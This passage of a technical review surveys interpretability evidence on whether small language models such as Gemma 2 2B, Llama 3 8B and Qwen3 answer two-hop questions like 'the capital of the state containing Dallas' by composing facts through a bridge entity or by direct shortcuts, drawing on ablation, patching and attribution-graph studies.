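They also checked the earlier hand-made groups. A language model was given only a human expert's description of a group and had to predict which answers the group would raise across the 50 questions. For the Texas group, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95, so the label is good. For "say Austin", the correlation was only 0.60.

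They then switched off the automatic groups one at a time. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question, and it stayed at 94% or more for 22 of the 25 groups tested. This helps to make up for the missing random comparison, because it shows that switching off a group of neurons does not generally disturb the answer. The exceptions include a group labelled "capital city first token" and one labelled "Dallas Texas". The table shows how switching off groups of these two kinds affected the answers to three questions. Arora and colleagues give the normal probability only for Dallas, so for the other two questions the second column shows typical values after switching off a group that had little effect.

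| Correct answer | Little or no disturbance | Capital group off | City-and-state group off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Austin 96.5% | Texas 93.4% | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Sacramento | Sacramento about 94% | California 87.1% | Sacramento 89.1%, Los 7.3% |
| Atlanta | Georgia about 63%, Atlanta about 34% | Georgia 96.5% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |

Without the capital group, Llama names the state in all three cases, as Gemma did in Lin's experiment.

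The last column fits the composition view less well. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cut the odds of "Austin" from about 28 to 1 to about even. The alternatives that became more likely were also capitals of other states, assuming "Oklahoma" is the start of "Oklahoma City". But "Austin" was still the most likely answer, even with the neurons for both the city and the state switched off. Either other neurons still carried the information, or attention brought enough of it from "Dallas" without them.

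For California, removing the group labelled "Los Angeles California" made hardly any difference. This may be because the label is misleading, as *ADAG* calls the same group "state tokens" in another list.

Llama gets the Georgia question wrong, ranking the state's name above the capital. Switching off a group of neurons labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead of "Georgia", at 43.6% against 34.0%, so the model had the right capital available but the bias outweighed it. Switching off the "Georgia Savannah" group greatly reduced the probability of "Atlanta" but left "Georgia" on top. If both words depended on one representation of Georgia, both probabilities should have fallen. More likely, several groups of neurons represent the state, or this group includes some direct association between Savannah and Atlanta.

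None of these removals can distinguish composition from a shortcut, because the automatic groups mix neurons for the head entity with neurons for the bridge entity. The similarity measure makes this likely, since a Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron both depend on the word "Dallas" and both raise "Austin", so $a$ and $b$ are high and the two end up in the same group. The hand-made circuit keeps Dallas and Texas apart but depends on human selection. Automating the grouping avoids that selection but hides the step from Dallas to Texas, which matters most here.

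### Qwen3: one large model and several other tasks

The evidence for Qwen3 is much thinner than for Gemma 2 2B. The published Qwen3 graphs mostly trace other tasks, and the detailed result on the Dallas question is for a model with 32 billion parameters, well outside the small range. (Patching experiments on Qwen3-8B and graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B are separate lines of evidence, which later sections take up.)

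Arora and colleagues also ran their automatic procedure on Qwen3 32B. They found a cleaner circuit than in Llama, and the model gave "Austin" a probability of nearly 100%. Only two of the 16 groups they switched off changed the answer. Switching off a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" to 2.6% and made "O", "S" and "Sac" more likely, which look like the beginnings of other capitals' names, such as Sacramento. Switching off a broad capitals group cut "Austin" to 1.0% and made "City" and "Dallas" more likely.

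Qwen3 32B differs from Llama in two ways. None of its 16 labels mentions Texas, and "Texas" was not among the five most likely answers when the capitals group was turned off. The missing label may only reflect how the procedure merges neurons. The missing answer is a real difference in behaviour, though it might be because another group suppresses state names. Removing that group raised "Texas" to only 0.7%. On this evidence, Qwen3 32B has neurons that link Dallas to Austin, but it is unknown whether they do so through Texas.

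For the smaller models, the tools were available before the experiments were run. When Lin announced Qwen3-4B graphs on Neuronpedia in August 2025, prompts were limited to 64 tokens and steering was not yet available. One Qwen3-4B graph on Neuronpedia traces the model's answer to "What is your name?", which is not a two-hop query.

The company BluelightAI has trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 that work with *circuit-tracer*. Its own write-up, *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders*, demonstrates them on Qwen3-1.7B with the prompt "Fact: The president of the United States in 2010 was", which the model continues with "Barack" with 74% probability. The graph has groups of features for "president", for years near 2010, for events of about that time, and for being about to name a political figure. Turning down the events group made the model name presidents from the 1970s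 and 1980s, and removing the year group made it name a range of presidents, none from the 2010s.

This question has two conditions but no unnamed intermediate entity, so it cannot show composition in the sense used here. It does show that features in a small Qwen3 model can combine to select an answer. The words "the United States" had little direct effect, probably because the model already interprets "president" as an American president, as BluelightAI suggests. This resembles a relation-object shortcut.

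*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses 200 attribution graphs per model for each circuit to study Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but it examines how an AI agent handles stored memories rather than two-hop recall. On Qwen3-8B, switching off the features involved in reading a memory lowered the probability of the output by 0.150, compared with 0.008 for random features. Attribution graphs can therefore find features that affect the output in a Qwen3 model of this size, so the lack of a comparable two-hop study is a gap in the research rather than a limit of the tools.

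### Query and value neurons

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making a claim about composition in a small Qwen3 model. It studies Qwen3-8B and GPT-J, an older open 6-billion-parameter model, to improve knowledge editing, which means changing a fact stored in a model's weights without retraining the model.

They distinguish value neurons from query neurons. A value neuron directly raises the probability of the answer, and its score is the increase in the answer's log probability when its output is added to the residual stream. A query neuron need not favour the answer. Its score measures how closely its output matches what a value neuron responds to, and therefore how strongly it can activate that neuron. They propose that the bridge entity acts through query neurons, which activate the value neurons for the next fact.

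The main test on two-hop questions used GPT-J. Removing the top 100 query neurons reduced the model's performance by 46.2% when they came from layer 16 and by 61.9% when they came from layer 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while other value neurons changed little.

So neurons in the middle layers do activate later ones that produce the answer. But a direct route from the head entity would also need earlier neurons to activate later ones, and the definition of a query neuron doesn't mention the bridge entity. Yang, Fan and colleagues found that the query neurons mostly promote unrelated words. Identifying these neurons with the bridge is therefore an interpretation. The paper is also inconsistent about where the neurons are. One passage places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although the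 model has only 28 layers.

The main example for Qwen3-8B, "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", requires only one fact. Removing 27 neurons that promote words including the correct answer reduced accuracy to 3.2%, while removing 27 other high-scoring neurons that don't promote such words left it at 59.4%.

One further trace does involve two facts. After editing the model, the researchers extended the prompt to ask where Duncan's sport originates. The model favoured "basketball", among other words, at "plays" and "of", and ranked "USA" first at the final word, "from". When the researchers masked the edit in the later layers that supply the answer, the score at "plays" barely changed, from 0.985 to 0.978, but the score at "from" fell from 0.948 to 0.560, and the model favoured vaguer words such as "country".

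This is far from definitive evidence that the information passes through the bridge entity, although they call it that. A language model predicts the next word at every position, and "basketball" is the natural next word after "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", so it would be there even if the model never used it again. The masking also doesn't test what composition predicts, which is that removing "basketball" should make the answer fail. It shows only that "basketball" survives when the answer step fails.

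Their editing method works well on Qwen3-8B, with 58.2% accuracy on multi-hop questions about edited facts, compared with 20.8% for PMET, the method it builds on. But the prompts in that test included worked examples with written reasoning that names the bridge entity. A model that follows those examples also writes the bridge entity down before answering, so the accuracy figures don't measure latent recall.

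## Replacing the bridge entity by patching: where it is read, and whether the steps come in order

Patching changes the original model's hidden states directly, so its results do not depend on a transcoder or a choice of neurons. The patching experiments also cover hundreds of questions about people, books and songs, whereas most of the steering evidence concerns capitals. The main models are Llama 3 8B (the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

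A patching result can support one of three claims about the bridge entity. The bridge is decodable if a researcher can recover "Texas" from the model's hidden states. It is usable if the model can get from Texas to Austin when given a representation of Texas. It is normally used if the model's answer depends on it when no one intervenes. Only normal use is composition, because a model that went straight from Dallas to Austin might still have a decodable and usable representation of Texas.

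### Decoding the bridge

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge in six open models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they discarded questions it could answer correctly without the head entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), because this suggests a shortcut.

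They then used Patchscopes, a method that makes a model describe one of its hidden states in words. The researcher copies the state from the two-hop question into a separate prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained enough information to identify him. Repeating this for every layer shows the first layer at which the bridge can be decoded.

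On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Patchscopes recovered the bridge from the last token of the head entity in 46% of cases, first at layer 8.9 on average. It recovered the answer from the last token of the question in 74% of cases, first at layer 13.5 on average. When the model could recall both facts separately but got the two-hop question wrong, the bridge first appeared three layers later, at layer 11.9 on average. This delay suggests that the model may fail because it resolves the bridge after the layers that store the second fact.

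The 46% is probably an underestimate, since Patchscopes also missed the answer in a quarter of the cases in which the model gave it. But a decodable bridge is a poor sign that the model will answer correctly. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looked at failures in which the model could use the same bridge and second relation when the question began with a different head entity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bridge was decodable at the last token in 63.7% of these failures and 52.9% of correct cases, while the answer was decodable in 39.4% of the failures and 71.2% of correct cases. In many of these failures, then, the model had the bridge but did not get from it to the answer.

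### Back-patching

Biran's team tested the idea that the bridge comes too late with an experiment they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong, and save the hidden state at one position after a later layer, say layer 15.
2. Run the same question again, and at an earlier layer, say layer 5, overwrite the state at the same position with the saved one.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers and generate an answer.
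4. Try other pairs of layers, and count the question as corrected if any pair produces the right answer.

The patch sends a partly finished computation back through layers the model has already used, so it adds no outside information. If the answer becomes correct, the model had the facts it needed but could not combine them in the layers available.

Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. For Llama 3 8B, it corrected 39% at the end of the head entity and 47% at the last token. This test is lenient, because a failure counted as corrected if any one of the 496 possible layer pairs in a 32-layer model worked. Biran and colleagues report no comparison with random patches, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

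Back-patching recovers far fewer failures when the layers are fixed in advance, at least in models that take images. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studies why three such models recall fewer facts about an entity in a picture than their underlying text-only models recall when the same entity is named. The image models recognise the entity only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs that would have supplied the facts. Back-patching over fixed layers recovered 13% of the failures. Copying in the text-only model's early MLP outputs recovered 35% at a well-chosen position and 16% at a random one. The results therefore support the lateness explanation in a second kind of model, but back-patching itself repairs few failures unless the researcher can pick the layers afterwards.

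Failures also have causes other than lateness. Yao and colleagues found a group of questions on which Llama 3 8B never used the bridge with the second relation, whatever the head entity. The bridge could be decoded at the last token in only 17.7% of these cases, and then not until about layer 21. Copying the state from the end of the first-hop phrase to the last token usually helped more than back-patching, so the bridge had often formed but not reached the last token. When the bridge did reach it, back-patching worked better, perhaps because it strengthened a weak signal.

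### Supplying the bridge: the reading window

The most direct way to test whether a model can use a bridge entity is to write it into the model. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. On 213 two-hop chains from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, the unmodified models answered 51 to 55% correctly. When asked about the second fact in each chain separately, they answered 86 to 91% correctly, so missing knowledge explains only a small part of the failures.

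A two-hop question might ask for the head of state of a person's country of citizenship. The phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" describes the bridge without naming it. If the country is Japan, Shi has the same model read a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and saves its state at "Japan" after a chosen layer. Shi then writes that state into the question at the same layer, at the last token of the phrase. The model still has to find the head of state by itself.

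The table shows the share of correct answers when Shi injected the bridge at a single layer, compared with leaving the question unchanged and with naming the country in the text.

| Model | No injection | Best injection | Bridge named | Layers where injection works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 2–10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 6–12 |

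All of these figures are far below 51 to 55% because Shi used different chains here, did not check that the models knew the second fact, and scored only one wording. The fair comparison is with the column in which the question names the bridge. Injecting a single hidden state achieves 60 to 90% of that accuracy.

The benefit fades beyond these layers, and late injection fails. Shi's explanation is that later positions in the question start collecting the bridge through attention in the middle layers, and a bridge that appears after this reading window opens is too late. To find where the window ends, Shi blocked attention from all later positions to the bridge position, starting at a given layer. The models kept at least 90% of their correct answers when the block began at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, or layer 26 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

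Injecting the bridge entity at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B does little, even though the model keeps reading it until layer 24. Presumably what the later positions read first affects what they read next, so the bridge has to be right from the start. In Gemma's graph of the Dallas prompt, the first Texas features at "Dallas" are in layers 4 and 7, which would be early enough if Gemma reads the bridge over a similar range of layers.

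In a second experiment, Shi used the 213 chains again, phrased as sentences to complete, and replaced the bridge state in the unmodified models with the state from the neutral sentence. Accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.43 to 0.57 in Llama 3 8B, and from 0.45 to 0.58 in Qwen3-8B.

If the models' own states had already represented the bridge properly, replacing them should have made no difference. The gain of 13 to 17 points therefore means that these states are often faulty, even for facts the models know. When the phrase ends in the person's name, the patch also overwrites the last token of that name, and with it much of what a direct route from the person to the answer would need. The models still did better than usual, so the bridge is enough to reach the answer for most of these questions.

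### Why a model can state a new fact but not chain it

The reading window also explains why a model fine-tuned (trained further) on text about a person's new citizenship almost always gives the new country when asked for it, but usually fails when a question needs that country as a bridge.

To answer the direct question, the model only has to produce "Japan" at the end of the prompt, so fine-tuning can succeed by changing late layers. A two-hop question needs Japan earlier, at the phrase that describes it. Shi measured whether the state at that phrase was closer to the model's usual state for the new country or for the old one. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, it was closer to the new country in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards. The second hop therefore still mostly read the old country, even though the model could output the new one. Replacing only that state with the state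 for the new country restored much of the lost accuracy, while replacing it with the state for an unrelated country did not.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related failure in small transformers that they trained from scratch on invented facts. The models learned every fact individually but saw only some of them in two-hop chains. They could answer a new chain if its second fact had appeared in a chain during training, but not if they had seen that fact only on its own. The lower layers still formed the correct bridge, but the upper layers had only learned to output an answer that was already present, which is all that a single fact requires of them. In both these models and Shi's, the model has stored a fact in a form that the other step cannot use, though in Shi's the second hop works and the bridge is wrong.

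Zhang's team also replaced the bridge state with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. This disrupted the answer early in training but not later, and the change coincided with the models learning to answer new chains. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) extends the result to chains of ten facts, in a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. It reports that swapping in the whole state for the same entity from another context preserved the answer in more than 98% of cases. Transformers can therefore learn a reusable bridge state, but invented facts give a model far fewer shortcuts to learn than ordinary training text does.

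### Does the patch carry the bridge or the answer?

The hidden state for Japan in a neutral sentence may contain a good deal about Japan, possibly including its head of state, so a successful patch could carry the answer as well as the bridge entity.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) has the best control for whether a patch carries the bridge entity or the answer, mostly in Gemma 2 27B. Its prompts are puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the model has to infer that each city is followed by its country's capital and answer "Ottawa". In other puzzles the correct answer is the country's telephone code. The researchers patched the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from a telephone-code puzzle into a capital puzzle with a different country. If the heads carried the answer, the model should have moved towards a telephone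 code.

The model's answer moved towards the capital of the other puzzle's country. That capital normally ranked in the hundreds or thousands, but it became the top answer in more than 40% of cases and reached the top ten in at least 73%. The heads' outputs were also similar whenever the country was the same, whether the puzzle named a city, a university or a landmark. The heads therefore seem to carry the country rather than the original place.

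The result is weaker for Gemma 2 2B, where it would be most useful to this report. The model has heads that behave in a similar way, but their effects are smaller and noisier, and it is much less accurate on the puzzles. The prompts also contain up to 20 worked examples, which may encourage composition more than a plain question does.

Yao's team tested ordinary questions such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". They replaced the representation of France at the last token with one of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". These swaps succeeded in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they replaced the second relation instead, such as currency with capital, only about 55% of swaps succeeded in either model.

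The 85% and 97% results show that the models can readily use the bridge at the last token. They probably overstate how much the models rely on it, because overwriting a state there can also erase whatever a direct association between the Eiffel Tower and the euro had already contributed.

### Layer-order inversion

The evidence so far suggests that models resolve the bridge first and the answer later. *Layer-Order Inversion* disputes that this order holds in general. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two, three or four hops, at the last tokens of the head entity and of the question. The main analysis covers questions for which the model answered both the full question and each separate fact correctly.

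For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was decodable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity was decodable at the head (layer 5.6). This order, which the paper calls layer-order inversion, should not occur if each step needs the result of the previous one.

For two-hop questions, the bridge becomes decodable before the answer on average, and the paper accordingly reports no inversion. But among the 258 individual two-hop questions for which both were decodable, the answer came first in 37.2%. The share was 46.0% for three-hop questions and 69.8% for four-hop questions.

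The reliability of the 37.2% depends on how well Patchscopes measures the first layer, and the published figures differ a lot. The table compares average first layers for two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answers correctly.

| Source | Bridge at end of first hop | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Yao and colleagues | 6.3 | 13.2 | 18.8 |
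| *Layer-Order Inversion* | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |

Estimates for the answer range from layer 10 to layer 19, though the questions differ and Yao's team used the version of the model trained for chat. All three sources place the bridge at the end of the first hop well before the answer. They differ on whether the bridge also comes before the answer at the last token, which is the order that matters if the second hop takes place there.

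Noise makes some inversions inevitable. In shallow layers, Patchscopes sometimes produces random text, which can match the answer by accident if it mentions a common country or city. The researchers therefore filtered out the outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained after filtering, so accidental matches are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Recall and extraction in place of steps

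To explain the inversions, the paper proposes that a model first recalls many possibly relevant facts at once, mainly in shallow MLP layers, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the one needed to answer the question. Recall happens at several positions, and at the end of the question, the words read so far may trigger recall of the answer before the model has identified the bridge entity. The paper compares this early signal to intuition.

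In this account a prediction is a sum over paths. For a two-hop question $x$, with head $e_1$, bridge $e_2$ and answer $e_3$:

$$P(e_3 \mid x) \approx P(\text{hop} \mid x)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct} \mid x)\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct}, x) + \cdots$$

The first term is composition, the second is direct recall, and the dots stand for any other paths. The paper does not measure these path probabilities, so the equation organises the evidence but does not predict the balance between paths.

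Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, had proposed something similar. They found that models often have many candidate bridges active at once in the middle layers. For a question about the first letter of a banana's colour, "yellow", "brown" and "green" may all be active, followed by "y", "b" and "g" in roughly the same order. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, a linear formula based on the candidate bridges' scores explained on average more than half of the variation in the scores of the possible answers. This is composition on several bridges at once, but the evidence is only correlational because they did not intervene on the bridges.

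*Layer-Order Inversion* includes a causal test that adds noise to the head entity, saves the resulting states, and copies them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, copying them into shallow layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than copying them in at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, patching the last tokens had much less effect than patching the head entity.

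The GPT-J result shows that information from the head entity reaches the end of the question early and affects the answer, but not that this information is the answer. Adding noise to the head entity disturbs everything the model derives from it, including the bridge entity, so the same drop could occur if the early information were about the bridge entity instead.

Another experiment gives further reason to doubt that an answer decodable in shallow layers has much influence in Llama 3 8B. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested single facts, such as the capital of France, in four models including this one. In early layers, replacing the state at "France" with the corresponding state from a prompt about another country changed the answer 90 to 100% of the time, but replacing the state at the last token did so only about 2% of the time. In Llama 3 8B, the last token's state did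 not reliably determine which country's capital the model named until about layer 20. Agarwal did not test two-hop questions, but the answer to those first becomes decodable at layer 10.1 on average, well before layer 20.

### Do the patching results contradict recall and extraction?

Supplying a better bridge raised accuracy in all three of Shi's models, and replacing France with China produced "Renminbi". These results contradict the strong version of the view that the bridge is a by-product, in which it never affects the answer.

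These results do not contradict the account as the paper states it, because that account includes composition as one path. Late injection's failure also fits both views, since either the second hop has already started without the bridge, as the ordered view holds, or the shallow layers that recall facts have already run. The paper explains back-patching as a way to strengthen shallow recall, whereas Biran and colleagues think it gives the second hop extra time.

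The two accounts predict different results when the bridge is missing or wrong. If the model depends on ordered steps, the answer should fail or change to match the wrong bridge. If direct recall also contributes, some answers should remain correct, and more of them in weaker models and on longer questions. The test has to leave the head entity readable, or it also removes the direct path.

Shi's attention block comes close to this test in unmodified models. Blocking the bridge position from the early layers onwards removed 40 to 48% of the answers that the models had been getting right, so more than half survived. Some of the survivors may be shortcuts. Others may have used a bridge representation that had formed at another token of the phrase, or that later positions had read before the block began. The answers that failed are ambiguous as well, because the blocked position often holds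 the end of the head's name as well as the bridge. (Shi also swapped head entities to look for answers that ignore the head, which is a different kind of shortcut.)

A test on authors raises the same question. Shi applied the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into token scores as if it came from the last layer, to prompts about 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B could name. At the end of "[title] was written by", the author's name was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for 78% of the works. In "The person who wrote [title] died in", the name was in the top ten at the bridge position for at most 0.1% of the works at any layer from 8 to 26.

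The model still answered 27% of such two-hop questions correctly. Replacing the bridge state at layer 8 with the model's usual state for the author raised this to 39%, so the model could use a clear representation of the author when given one. For the original 27%, either the bridge state represented the author in a form that the logit lens cannot read, or the model reached the answers without representing the author there. Shi tried to learn a single linear conversion from the bridge states to the usual author states, but it did not help with authors left out of the fitting. This is evidence against a clean representation in a uniform but unfamiliar format, though not against a more irregular one.

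The Gemma 2 27B puzzles show that a model can also represent a bridge without relying on it much. With only two worked examples, the outputs of the two heads in layer 24 already differed noticeably by country, but swapping those outputs had little effect on the answer. With 20 examples, the same swap often changed the answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* suggests that how much a model uses a bridge it represents can depend on the prompt.

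## The case that direct associations do much of the work

In an August 2025 joint report on circuit tracing by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, Lindsey and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B's attribution graphs for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They found that the model used an intermediate Texas step "in addition to" paths going straight from Dallas to Austin.

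On a direct path, attention at the last word copies information from the "Dallas" position, and this information raises the probability of "Austin" with no Texas feature in between. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how strong these paths are, and some of them may be artefacts of the transcoder. But when Hanna and colleagues performed the swap on the same prompt, "Austin" kept some of its probability, as it would if a direct path were still contributing.

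In the strong form of the shortcut view, direct associations supply most of the answer and the Texas step adds only a little. This is plausible. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, however it does so, and a direct association takes one recall while composition takes two in sequence. For well-known pairs like Dallas and Austin, the training text also offers many chances to learn the direct association.

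### Three kinds of shortcut

The simplest kind of shortcut is a memorised link between the head entity and the answer. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters. The answer is Atlanta, and they counted 25,834 co-occurrences of "Fanta" and "Atlanta" in English Wikipedia. That count looks too high for the drink alone and may include words such as "Fantasy". Another question asks for the head of state of the musician Jerry Rivers's country, with Donald Trump as the answer, and they counted no co-occurrences of Rivers and Trump. A model could therefore have memorised the link for Fanta, but probably not the one for Rivers.

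A model can also guess from the relation alone, naming a well-known capital regardless of the city. Birardi and Paulo found a possible sign of this in Gemma. Using the best combination of city, state and capital features for each pair of states, they redirected the answer in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, but hardly ever when the target state was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. They suggest that the capitals of these states start with low logits, since Gemma often fails to name them even without steering. This could reflect a general preference for famous capitals, or Gemma may not know these capitals well.

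Lastly, several weak associations can together produce the right answer. "Dallas" might make Texan cities in general more likely, while "capital" makes capitals more likely. Neither association is enough to pick out Austin, but Austin is the only city that both make more likely.

The three mechanisms predict different things when the question changes:

| Shortcut | Largest city in the state containing Dallas | Capital of the state containing Oakland |
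|---|---|---|
| Memorised link from Dallas to Austin | Still favours Austin | No longer favours Austin |
| Guess from the relation alone | No longer favours Austin | Favours the same capitals as before |
| Weak hints that add up | Favours Houston | Favours Sacramento |

Adding up hints gives the right answer to both new questions, as composition would, so it is not obvious that this method should count as a shortcut.

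### Adding up weak hints

The main evidence for this mechanism is an older study of single facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave the open model Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They converted each attention head's output into logits and split those logits by the words the head had read from.

Subject heads got over ten times as much of their support for the right answer from the subject ("Colosseum") as from the relation ("country of"), and they raised the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads had the opposite ratio and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads did both, and the MLPs at the last word raised the scores of countries in general without favouring the right one. "Italy" scored highest because all of these components supported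 it.

The heads also acted somewhat independently. One subject head raised "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where a sport cannot be the answer. Patching the top few relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues explain the idea with a toy model that recognises multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Multiples of 6 score 0.5 and all other numbers score below zero (4 scores −0.5, for example), although neither circuit tests for multiples of 6. The researchers speculate that models tend to learn this arrangement because adding up several shallow circuits takes fewer steps than a chain.

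For the Dallas question, the corresponding sum would be roughly

$$z_{\text{Austin}} \approx f(\text{Dallas}, \text{Austin}) + g(\text{capital}, \text{Austin})$$

where $f$ is the support from the city and $g$ the support from the relation. Whether this is a shortcut depends on where $f$ comes from. If the model learned separately that Dallas goes with Austin, with Houston and with San Antonio, then nothing in the sum represents Texas, and the route is a shortcut. But suppose that a single internal signal raises all Texan cities together, and that Houston or El Paso would activate it too. That signal is a representation of Texas, and the model is using it to find the answer.

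Testing a city near another state's capital could distinguish direct associations from composition through the state. Council Bluffs is in Iowa but is closer to Lincoln, the capital of Nebraska, than to Des Moines. Associations with the city itself might favour Lincoln, while a signal for Iowa would favour Des Moines.

If the hint comes from a signal for the state, additive recall differs little from composition. The model would need to know that Austin is in Texas and that it is a capital, rather than recalling "the capital of Texas" as one fact. The later graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma have this additive form, with Texas features and "say a capital" features jointly raising "Austin". Additive recall therefore supports the shortcut view only where the hints come from the city named in the prompt. The Pythia study can't show whether they do, because its prompts have no bridge entity.

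### Old answers that survive an edit

Knowledge editing can distinguish a memorised link from composition. After an edit to the fact that leads to the bridge entity, a composed answer should change and a memorised one should stay the same. Ju and colleagues give the example of editing a model so that it places the next Olympic Games in France instead of Japan. Its answer for the continent should then change from Asia to Europe, but would remain Asia if the model relied on a direct link from "the next Olympic Games" to "Asia".

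They applied three editing methods to GPT-J and Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, using 3,000 chains of two to four facts from MQuAKE. They asked each multi-hop question in three wordings, and counted a shortcut failure when the edited model got each individual fact right but still gave the old answer to the full question. Depending on the model and method, 15 to 24% of the chains had at least one such failure. In the chains that failed in all three wordings, the starting entity and the answer tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia.

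Later work makes these failures harder to interpret. Shi found that a fine-tuned model could state a person's new country while its internal state at the bridge position still resembled the one for the old country. In that case, the model composes the two facts but uses the outdated country, and Ju's team would have counted the resulting old answer as a shortcut. The link between these failures and co-occurrence is evidence for memorisation, but famous entities also have better-learned facts, which may be harder to overwrite.

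Ju's team also tried to remove the shortcuts. For chains whose head and answer co-occurred more than ten times, they found the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answer in all three wordings and set them to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, this reduced shortcut failures from 29–32% of chains to 21–25%, but the share of chains with at least one correct new answer changed by only −1 to +3 percentage points. If shortcuts had been hiding working two-step routes, removing them should have produced many more correct answers. The team chose neurons that supported the old answer, so zeroing them would make that answer less likely whichever route had produced it.

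There are other signs of direct recall. *Layer-Order Inversion* cites earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), concludes that models frequently bypass the bridge through direct associations, though it relies partly on Ju's results. (Tests that exclude shortcuts by design are better evidence on how often this happens.)

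A model can correctly answer questions that combine facts in unfamiliar ways and still be using a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, and small transformers could then answer two-hop questions of a kind they had not seen in training. But when the paper examined a one-layer model, the solution was a form of shortcut rather than step-by-step inference. The paper also reports widespread shortcut-like memorisation in modern language models that had no explicit two-hop training.

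### Tasks in which the bridge never appears

More direct evidence comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a film to its director's year of birth. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, each with only an input and an output. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out the wording of the two relations to avoid encouraging composition.

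For questions where the model got both steps and the final answer right, the study used the logit lens to look for the bridge entity at every layer. Each layer's score was one divided by the bridge's rank among all tokens, so a bridge ranked tenth scored 0.1. The question's score was the highest across all layers.

When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. Across all tasks, 82% of correct answers had a bridge score either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5, so most showed either little trace of the intermediate answer or a clear one. Tasks with a stronger trace were only slightly more accurate ($r^2 = 0.22$), which suggests that direct recall can work well.

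Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a good predictor of which route a model takes on a task. For each task, they fitted a geometric translation, or shift, from the model's initial representation of the input, such as a film title, to its output representation of the answer, skipping the layers between them. The better this translation fitted new examples, the weaker the trace of the bridge ($r^2 = 0.65$). The average $r^2$ across all the models they tested, including Llama 3 8B, was 0.66. A model may therefore use direct recall when the relation between the head and the answer is simple enough to represent in one step, and composition otherwise. However, this is a correlation across only a dozen tasks; the other six had too few correct answers to include.

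The film result may be less surprising than it looks. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1942" is "194". A rough estimate of the film's release date would make that token much easier to guess, even if the model had not identified the director or memorised the year.

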